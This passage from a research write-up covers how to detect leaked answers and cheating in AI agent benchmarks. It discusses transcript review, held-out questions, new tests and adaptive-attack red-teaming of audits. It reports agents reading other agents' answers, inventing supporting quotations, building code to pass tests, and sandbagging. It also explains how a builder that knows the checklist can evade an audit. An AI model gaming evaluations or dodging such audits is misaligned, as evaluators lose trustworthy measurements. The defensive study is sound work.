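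Leaks of this kind are easy to create when the same people write the tasks and the grading rules, because their notes about a task tend to describe what the rules require. They can also arise when a model writes the task material. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents in conversations with a simulated user who reports a bug. The program that prepares the user's hints has access to the official fix, so a hint might name a function that exists only in that fix. Wu and colleagues forbid such names, check the hints after generating them, and reject a task if they can't produce a set of hints without leaks.

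An outside auditor could check Build-and-Find for the same problem without rerunning any agents. Lin's program for generating the prompts is public and deterministic, so the auditor could recreate them and search for gold answers or references to the specification. Its scores alone are unlikely to reveal a leaky prompt, because finders already get 97.2% without the software.

### Reviewing transcripts at scale

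Build-and-Find produced 1,728 transcripts from finders that had access to the software, too many to read closely by hand. Reading a small sample is likely to miss rare events. Only one finder in the main analysis got other finders' answers from a search, and a random sample of 50 transcripts would have had about a 3% chance of including that finder's transcript.

CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, had the same difficulty with its own evaluations. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which language models score each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark. People then validated every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

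According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it helped to start with model reviewers that flagged too much. For example, CAISI asked them to flag any internet search, or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged cases and used them to refine the rules. They could discard false alarms, but they would never see cases the models missed.

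For Build-and-Find, a first version of such a rule might flag every command that accesses a path outside the finder's directory. Most matches would be harmless, such as a compiler reading its own libraries. A later version could exclude those paths and focus on the specification, the question files and other finders' directories.

CAISI found several ways to make the model reviewers more reliable:

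- Tell them whether the agent succeeded, which they had trouble working out from the transcript.
- Give them the intended solution, so that they can recognise an unintended one.
- Show them examples of behaviour that counts as cheating and behaviour that doesn't.
- Ask them for the number of the suspicious message, so that a person can find it quickly.

The second of these creates its own risk, because an agent might find the solutions once somebody distributes them. CAISI suggests that benchmark designers could share them only on request.

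CAISI also combines scores from several model reviewers, which reduces the effect of any one reviewer's mistakes. Disagreements between reviewers are useful too, because they often show that a rule is unclear.

Results from UserSWE suggest that the choice of reviewer can matter a lot. In UserSWE, one model judges each turn of the conversation, and a model from another company checks the judgment before it counts. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of the judgments it checked, while Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. Because each model reviewed the other's judgments, the figures don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter or Opus 5 gave it more mistakes to correct. The judgments were also about bug fixes, and reviewers looking for leaks might agree more often.

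With this much room for disagreement, a flag alone shouldn't void a score. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs would flag about 35 of Lin's 1,728, far more than the number known to have found answers. Ye and Lin use their warning signals to send runs to a person for review, and advise against using them to pass or fail runs automatically. Wu and colleagues take a related approach to bug fixes, where judges must rely on tests that have been run, and a model's opinion counts only where those tests leave a question open.

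CAISI is more open to automation. If cheating is rare, CAISI suggests that people find and discard the affected runs. If it is common, a model could check for rule violations during scoring and mark those runs as failures. This seems reasonable for a clear rule, such as a ban on opening a particular file, but it would be riskier for a rule that depends on why the agent opened the file.

Keeping transcripts also lets auditors later check for leaks that nobody knew about at the time. Agents on SWE-bench Verified could find information about future versions of the code in the project's history. When this became known, outsiders could use the published transcripts to work out how much it had affected the leaderboard.

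### What a transcript doesn't show

A transcript can show that an agent opened a file of answers, but not whether it used them. The three finders in Lin's control that read such files did badly, so at least some of them ignored the answers or misapplied them. An auditor should probably exclude these runs anyway, and report the results with and without them, as Lin did. Accuracy is 96.6% when only those three runs are excluded and 97.2% when all 11 are.

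The log may also be incomplete. When Ye and Lin ran GPT-5.1 through a particular connection, the record of its reasoning came back empty without any error message. Some coding tools start subagents, which are helper agents with their own conversations, and the main agent's log may leave out what they read. An agent can also write a short script that opens a file whose name never appears in the output.

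Normal-looking activity also doesn't prove that an answer came from the right source. Ye and Lin once found a model that gave correct values without opening the datasheet and made up quotations to support them. A person reading a transcript noticed that it contained no tool calls. A technical setting had prevented the model from using its tools. The model may have known the values from training, or the prompt may have supplied them if the leak was still open at the time.

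Ye and Lin then wrote two simple rules to catch such runs. One flags a correct answer if the agent never opened any part of the document. The other flags a correct answer if the agent opened the document but never searched the text or extracted a table. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 ordinary runs and caught all 50 planted failures. But Ye and Lin had created those failures by removing the same tools whose use the rules check, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the rules would catch other kinds of failure.

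In a harder test, the agents could use all their tools, but the tools returned either nothing or the text of a different datasheet. Of 100 runs with two models, eight produced an answer, all of them wrong. In six of these, the agents had accurately copied values from the wrong datasheet, and in the other two the values appeared to come from memory. The two rules couldn't catch any of these answers because the agents had made all the expected tool calls.

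Checking quotations works better here. None of the passages that agents quoted from the substituted datasheet appeared in the right one, so a script could flag them all. A benchmark like Build-and-Find could require each finder to quote the code that supports its answer, and could check that the quoted code exists. But a finder that already has the answer can easily look for supporting code afterwards. Its transcript would then look much like that of a finder that worked out the answer, though it might go to the right file unusually quickly.

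Answers learned in training are the hardest leaks to detect, because the agent can use them without opening anything during the run. Asking new questions about the same software would reveal more than reading the log more closely, since a finder that had memorised the old answers would have to go back to the code.

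## What happens when the builder knows what the auditor looks for?

An audit that catches a careless builder may miss a builder that knows what the audit checks and shapes its output to pass. This is called an adaptive attack. How hard it is to catch depends on what the builder knows, what it can change and what feedback it gets, all of which are specified in a threat model.

### What the builder knows and can do

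A builder that knows the questions can choose which facts to show the finder. If it knows the checklist, it can predict what will look suspicious. Knowing which model will act as the finder might also help. Lin found that finders did slightly better than expected on software by models from their own family, although nobody intended this.

The builder should be able to change only the artifact. If it can also access the questions, the finder's instructions or the scoring code, the auditor has a security problem that reading the artifact won't solve.

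Feedback may be the greatest advantage of all. A builder that sees its score after each change can keep whatever worked without understanding why, and if it also sees the audit's verdict, it can learn to avoid detection in the same way. The experiments so far gave their builders quite different opportunities:

| Setting | Test questions | Feedback to the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Build-and-Find | Hidden | None |
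| *Building to the Test*, runs with access | Test names only | Pass or fail for each test |
| Agentic-imodels | 43 of 200 visible | Score after each change |
| Worst case for an auditor | All visible | Score and audit verdict after each change |

Build-and-Find won't stay in the top row for long. Lin has published the specifications, the question banks and the list of signs, so later models may have been trained on all of them. Hiding the question file from such a model would achieve little, so Lin recommends private sets of tasks.

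### Why a list of signs gives no guarantee

A finder can use an answer in any wording it understands, including forms that a checklist doesn't cover. A builder that has the checklist can also check its own work against it before submitting, so an auditor learns very little about that builder when the work passes.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 builds contain leaks, and that an audit catches 80% of leaky builds and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It clears 20 leaky builds and 855 honest ones, so about 2.3% of the cleared builds have leaks. If the builders adapt and the audit catches only 5% of leaky builds, it clears 95 of them along with the same 855 honest ones. Then 10% of the cleared builds have leaks, the same share as before the audit.

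Lin presents the inspection as a check on the 47 builds and leaves adaptive attacks to a separate test. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that deliberately underperform, suggests that this distinction matters. It found that a text audit scored 0.978 against a fixed attack but 0.560 once the attack adapted, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

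A longer list would help only up to a point. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor that looks for flaws in benchmarks. It used ready-made scanning rules to speed up the work, but a model still examined each benchmark because the rules missed some kinds of flaw, especially errors of logic. For leaked answers, it makes sense to add checks that don't depend on recognising the leaked text.

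### Comparing with finders that have no software

In a question-only control, the finder answers the questions without seeing the artifact. Subtracting this score from the finder's score with the artifact gives how much the artifact helped, whether through clear code or leaked answers.

In Build-and-Find, finders did about as well without the artifact (97.2%) as with it (96.7%), so accuracy can't reveal a leak there. Lin reports a difference of −0.4 percentage points on matched runs (95% interval −3.2 to +2.6).

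The results varied widely between finders. Six of the 12 did worse with the software than without it. One possible reason is that the software often departs from the specification, so a finder that correctly reports what the code does can lose a mark that a guesser would get. But MiMo 2.5 Pro at low reasoning effort gained 12.9 points overall and 36.7 points on the ten questions that Lin picked as hard to guess.

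A finder that guesses badly is more useful to an auditor because its score has room to rise. If one builder's software helped such a finder far more than the others' did, that would be worth investigating. But it wouldn't prove a leak, because unusually clear software would have the same effect.

### Asking without answer choices

Lin's test without answer choices used eight of the ten hard-to-guess questions, because the other two ask which option doesn't fit the design and so need a list. When finders had answer choices, they got all 48 answers right both with and without the software. When the choices were removed, they got 38 of 48 right with the software and 13 of 48 without it.

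Removing the answer choices makes leaked option letters and hints about the longest option useless. It also makes the software's contribution visible, which the multiple-choice test did not. But an auditor still can't tell from the higher score whether the finder understood the code or read the answer in the README.

Questions about features the software lacks can be more revealing, because working code can't have supplied the answer. According to Lin's later label check, three of the eight questions concern features that these builds lack, don't clearly have or implement differently. Finders still gave the gold answer to those three questions 10 times out of 18 with the software, and 4 out of 18 without it.

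False documentation could produce this pattern, as could a partly built feature that satisfied the grading rubric but not the stricter label check. With so few answers, it could also be luck. Lin judged that all 48 answers given with the software cited files containing the code they described, which makes a partly built feature more plausible. One way to investigate is to read what the two builds' documentation claims about these features.

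The grading wasn't fully blind either. Lin hid which answers came from finders that had the software, but only those answers cited files, so they were often easy to identify. The whole check used 9.85 million tokens, about 1% of what the finders used in the main study, so repeating it with more builds and a second grader would be practical.

### Checking the evidence for correct answers

A finder that copied its answer from leaked text might have no code to support it. Lin judged that the cited evidence fully supported 65 of the 72 correct answers sampled.

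However, 23 of the 65 supported answers (35%) concern features that Lin later relabelled as not implemented as specified. The relabelling affected 33% of all scored combinations of build and question (195 of 592), so answers that passed the evidence check were about as likely as any others to concern such a feature. This suggests that the check was poor at detecting when the code didn't do what the chosen option described.

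Part of the problem may be that one option can make several claims. Code that satisfies most of them can look like good support for the whole option. For example, the gold option for the routing question includes a memory limit that almost no build meets. Lin suggests that future tasks could include independently validated evidence for each answer, so graders could check every answer against it. An auditor could also break long options into separate claims.

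On the 195 relabelled combinations, finders chose the gold option in 6,829 of 7,020 answers (97.3%), even though the code mostly didn't contain what the option described. Prior knowledge explains this result as well as a leak would, since finders given no software chose the gold option 97.2% of the time.

The question format also contributes. Lin moved 190 of the 195 to a category for absent or ambiguous features and the other five to a category for features with a different design. When a feature is missing, all four options may be false, but the finder still has to choose one. Adding a fifth option, "the software does none of these", would make such cases much more informative. If finders still preferred the gold option, an auditor could look in their transcripts for what persuaded them.

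### Keeping some questions back

Singh and colleagues found the recited answers in Agentic-imodels through held-out questions, which the builder had no access to while it worked. Such questions are a good defence against answers written for particular questions, because the auditor doesn't need to know how the builder worded those answers.

*SpecBench* (2026) uses a similar split to study agents that repeatedly improve a program. The agent works towards a public score from a limited set of test cases, while the researchers keep a private score from the full set. One of its measures, the hacking gap, compares how much each score improved relative to its starting point:

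$$\text{hacking gap}=\frac{\text{public improvement}}{\text{public baseline}}-\frac{\text{private improvement}}{\text{private baseline}}$$

For example, if the public score rises from 50 to 80 and the private score from 50 to 60, the improvements are 60% and 20%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

For Build-and-Find, inspection effort would be a better comparison than accuracy, which is already so close to its maximum. Suppose finders need to inspect 10,000 bytes of one builder's software to answer the original questions, but 60,000 bytes to answer new questions of similar difficulty. If the other builders' software takes about the same effort on both sets, the first builder has probably put something in its software specifically for the original questions.

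A gap can also arise without a leak. If a builder tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, it will tend to keep a lucky one. Suppose all 50 are equally good, and luck moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 6 points. The best score will be 13 or 14 points too high on average, and that advantage will disappear on new questions. An auditor can estimate this effect from honest builders that had the same number of attempts.

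*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) cites studies in which coding agents showed a wider gap between visible and held-out results on longer and more complex tasks. Building a whole repository is usually a long task, so results from short programming exercises may understate the problem.

Held-out questions stop being held out once someone publishes them or gives builders enough feedback on them, so a benchmark needs a supply of new ones. Lin would allow language models to draft questions for future task sets, as long as the acceptance rules are fixed before anyone evaluates a builder. Each question would have to pass tests of how easily finders can guess it, with and without answer choices, and a person would review the gold answer. A builder may still be good at predicting questions drafted by a similar model.

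### Putting the questions behind an interface

If builders need feedback while they work, the benchmark can provide it through an interface that returns only a score, as Singh and colleagues suggest. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents score their work through an evaluator they can't edit, but they can also access the correct values, and only an instruction forbids using them directly. This suits a benchmark that tests whether agents take shortcuts. A benchmark that needs to protect its question bank should run the evaluator where the builder can't access its files.

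A secure interface stops builders from copying the tests, but not from building to them. The builders in *Building to the Test* never saw the tests, yet more than half of the demos from runs with access bypassed part of the library. A benchmark can reduce the pressure to do this by limiting submissions and returning only an overall score, but honest builders would then get less help finding their mistakes.

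### Removing the documentation

Lin proposes giving finders restricted views of the same software, such as only the README, only the source files, or only the source files and tests. Nobody has yet run this for Build-and-Find. If an answer appears only in the README, a finder without the README will have to work it out from the code or guess.

Finders will also do worse without honest documentation, so a drop in performance isn't enough to show a leak. The comparison is more useful in combination with new questions. These figures for inspection effort are invented:

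| Software | Original questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest builder, complete | 40,000 bytes | 42,000 bytes |
| Honest builder, no documentation | 55,000 bytes | 57,000 bytes |
| Leaking builder, complete | 10,000 bytes | 58,000 bytes |
| Leaking builder, no documentation | 60,000 bytes | 60,000 bytes |

The honest builder's documentation saves 15,000 bytes on either set of questions. The leaking builder's documentation saves 50,000 bytes on the original questions and only 2,000 on the new ones.

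An auditor would have to decide what counts as documentation. A view with only source files still includes comments unless someone strips them out, and test names and configuration files can also contain text. Removing too much would make the software harder to understand for reasons unrelated to leaks.

Running one restricted view with all 12 finders and three trials per build would take 1,476 runs. At the main study's average of about 540,000 tokens per run, that comes to roughly 800 million tokens. Using two finders and one trial per build would take 82 runs and about 44 million tokens, and might be enough to identify builds that need a closer look.

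### Writing new tests for the code

Besides checking the finder's answers, an auditor can test whether the software does what its documentation claims. The builders' own tests are not much help with this. In Lin's study, 2,060 of the 2,061 tests they wrote passed, although no builder had implemented more than 83.3% of the specified features according to the corrected labels.

In *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads each submission and then writes new tests for it. The model splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the submission may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. A test counts only if the submission fails it and the benchmark's reference solution passes it. A second model then checks that the task description asked for the behaviour being tested.

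They applied this to 4,487 submissions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks, and rejected 1,545 (34.4%). Rejecting these lowered the success rate across all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. The share rejected ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though the SWE-Marathon figure comes from only 28 submissions for two tasks.

In one case, a program had to report how many notes it couldn't move because of a conflict. The official test contained only one conflict, and GPT-5.6 Sol's code reported one failure however many conflicts there were. A new test with more conflicts exposed the error. Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent, partly because the task description mentioned "one failure".

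SWE-ABS strengthens a benchmark's tests before seeing any submissions. On three of the benchmarks, it caught only 9.9% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected. A reduced version of the audit, which examines a few submissions for each task and reuses the resulting tests on the others, caught 72.4% at 15.4% of the cost. This is decent evidence that a check works better when the auditor can respond to what the builder did.

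However, the cheaper version made many more doubtful rejections. The full audit had rejected only 49.2% of the submissions that the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to unclear task descriptions, which they found in 29 of the 113 tasks on one benchmark. These percentages measure agreement with the full audit rather than with human reviewers, so they don't show how many of the 1,545 rejections were correct.

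In Build-and-Find, new tests could expose a README that describes behaviour the program doesn't have, but they couldn't show where a true sentence in the README came from. They also couldn't settle many questions about internal structure, because a test can record the order in which middleware runs but not whether the code stores the middleware as a list of trait objects. Build-and-Find has no reference solutions, so an auditor would have to write one for each task to check the new tests.

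### Designing a fair adaptive test

Someone has to attack an audit to find out how well it withstands a builder who adapts to it. Wang and colleagues recommend adversarial tests before a benchmark's release. They also repeatedly attacked and repaired four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws, which reduced the share of tasks open to gaming from nearly 100% to under 10%. A benchmark that resists one attacker may still be vulnerable to another, so the final test is better done by people who didn't design the defences.

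To test an audit for leaked answers, an attack team could direct builders to raise the finder's score without making the software clearer. A separate audit team would examine those builds mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. The ordinary builds should come from the same models and tasks, with the same number of attempts. This resembles a test with planted leaks, except that the people planting them can respond to the audit. A referee should keep the held-out questions and the list of attacked builds.

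Both teams need fixed budgets, including limits on builds, submissions and tokens for the attackers and on reading hours for the auditors. The referee should also state the threat model. It would help to run the test once with attackers who know only that an audit exists, and again with attackers who have the checklist and see the verdict after each round. The drop in detection from the first run to the second would show how much the audit depends on secrecy. The auditors should settle their rules before they see the final builds.

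An attack should count only if it works. The referee can check this by comparing the finder's improvement on the original questions with its improvement on the held-out ones. Without this requirement, the attackers could avoid detection by producing builds that leak nothing useful.

Suppose the auditors examine 40 builds with working attacks and 40 honest ones. They flag 30 of the attacked builds and four of the honest ones, giving a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The 95% intervals are wide, roughly 59% to 87% for detection and 3% to 24% for false alarms. They would be even wider if most of the attacks used the same idea, so the results should include a separate detection rate for each kind of attack.

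The false-alarm rate matters a lot when leaks are rare. If 50 of 1,000 new builds had leaks, an audit with these rates would flag about 38 of them and 95 honest builds. About seven in ten flags would be wrong, so a benchmark that disqualified every flagged build would mostly punish honest builders.

If each build used as many tokens as the average build in Lin's study, the 80 builds would use about 600 million, not counting finders or failed attacks. With a limited number of tokens, the attackers may still be improving when the test ends, so the results should show the detection rate after each round. If the rate was still falling in the last round, a longer attack would probably have lowered it further.
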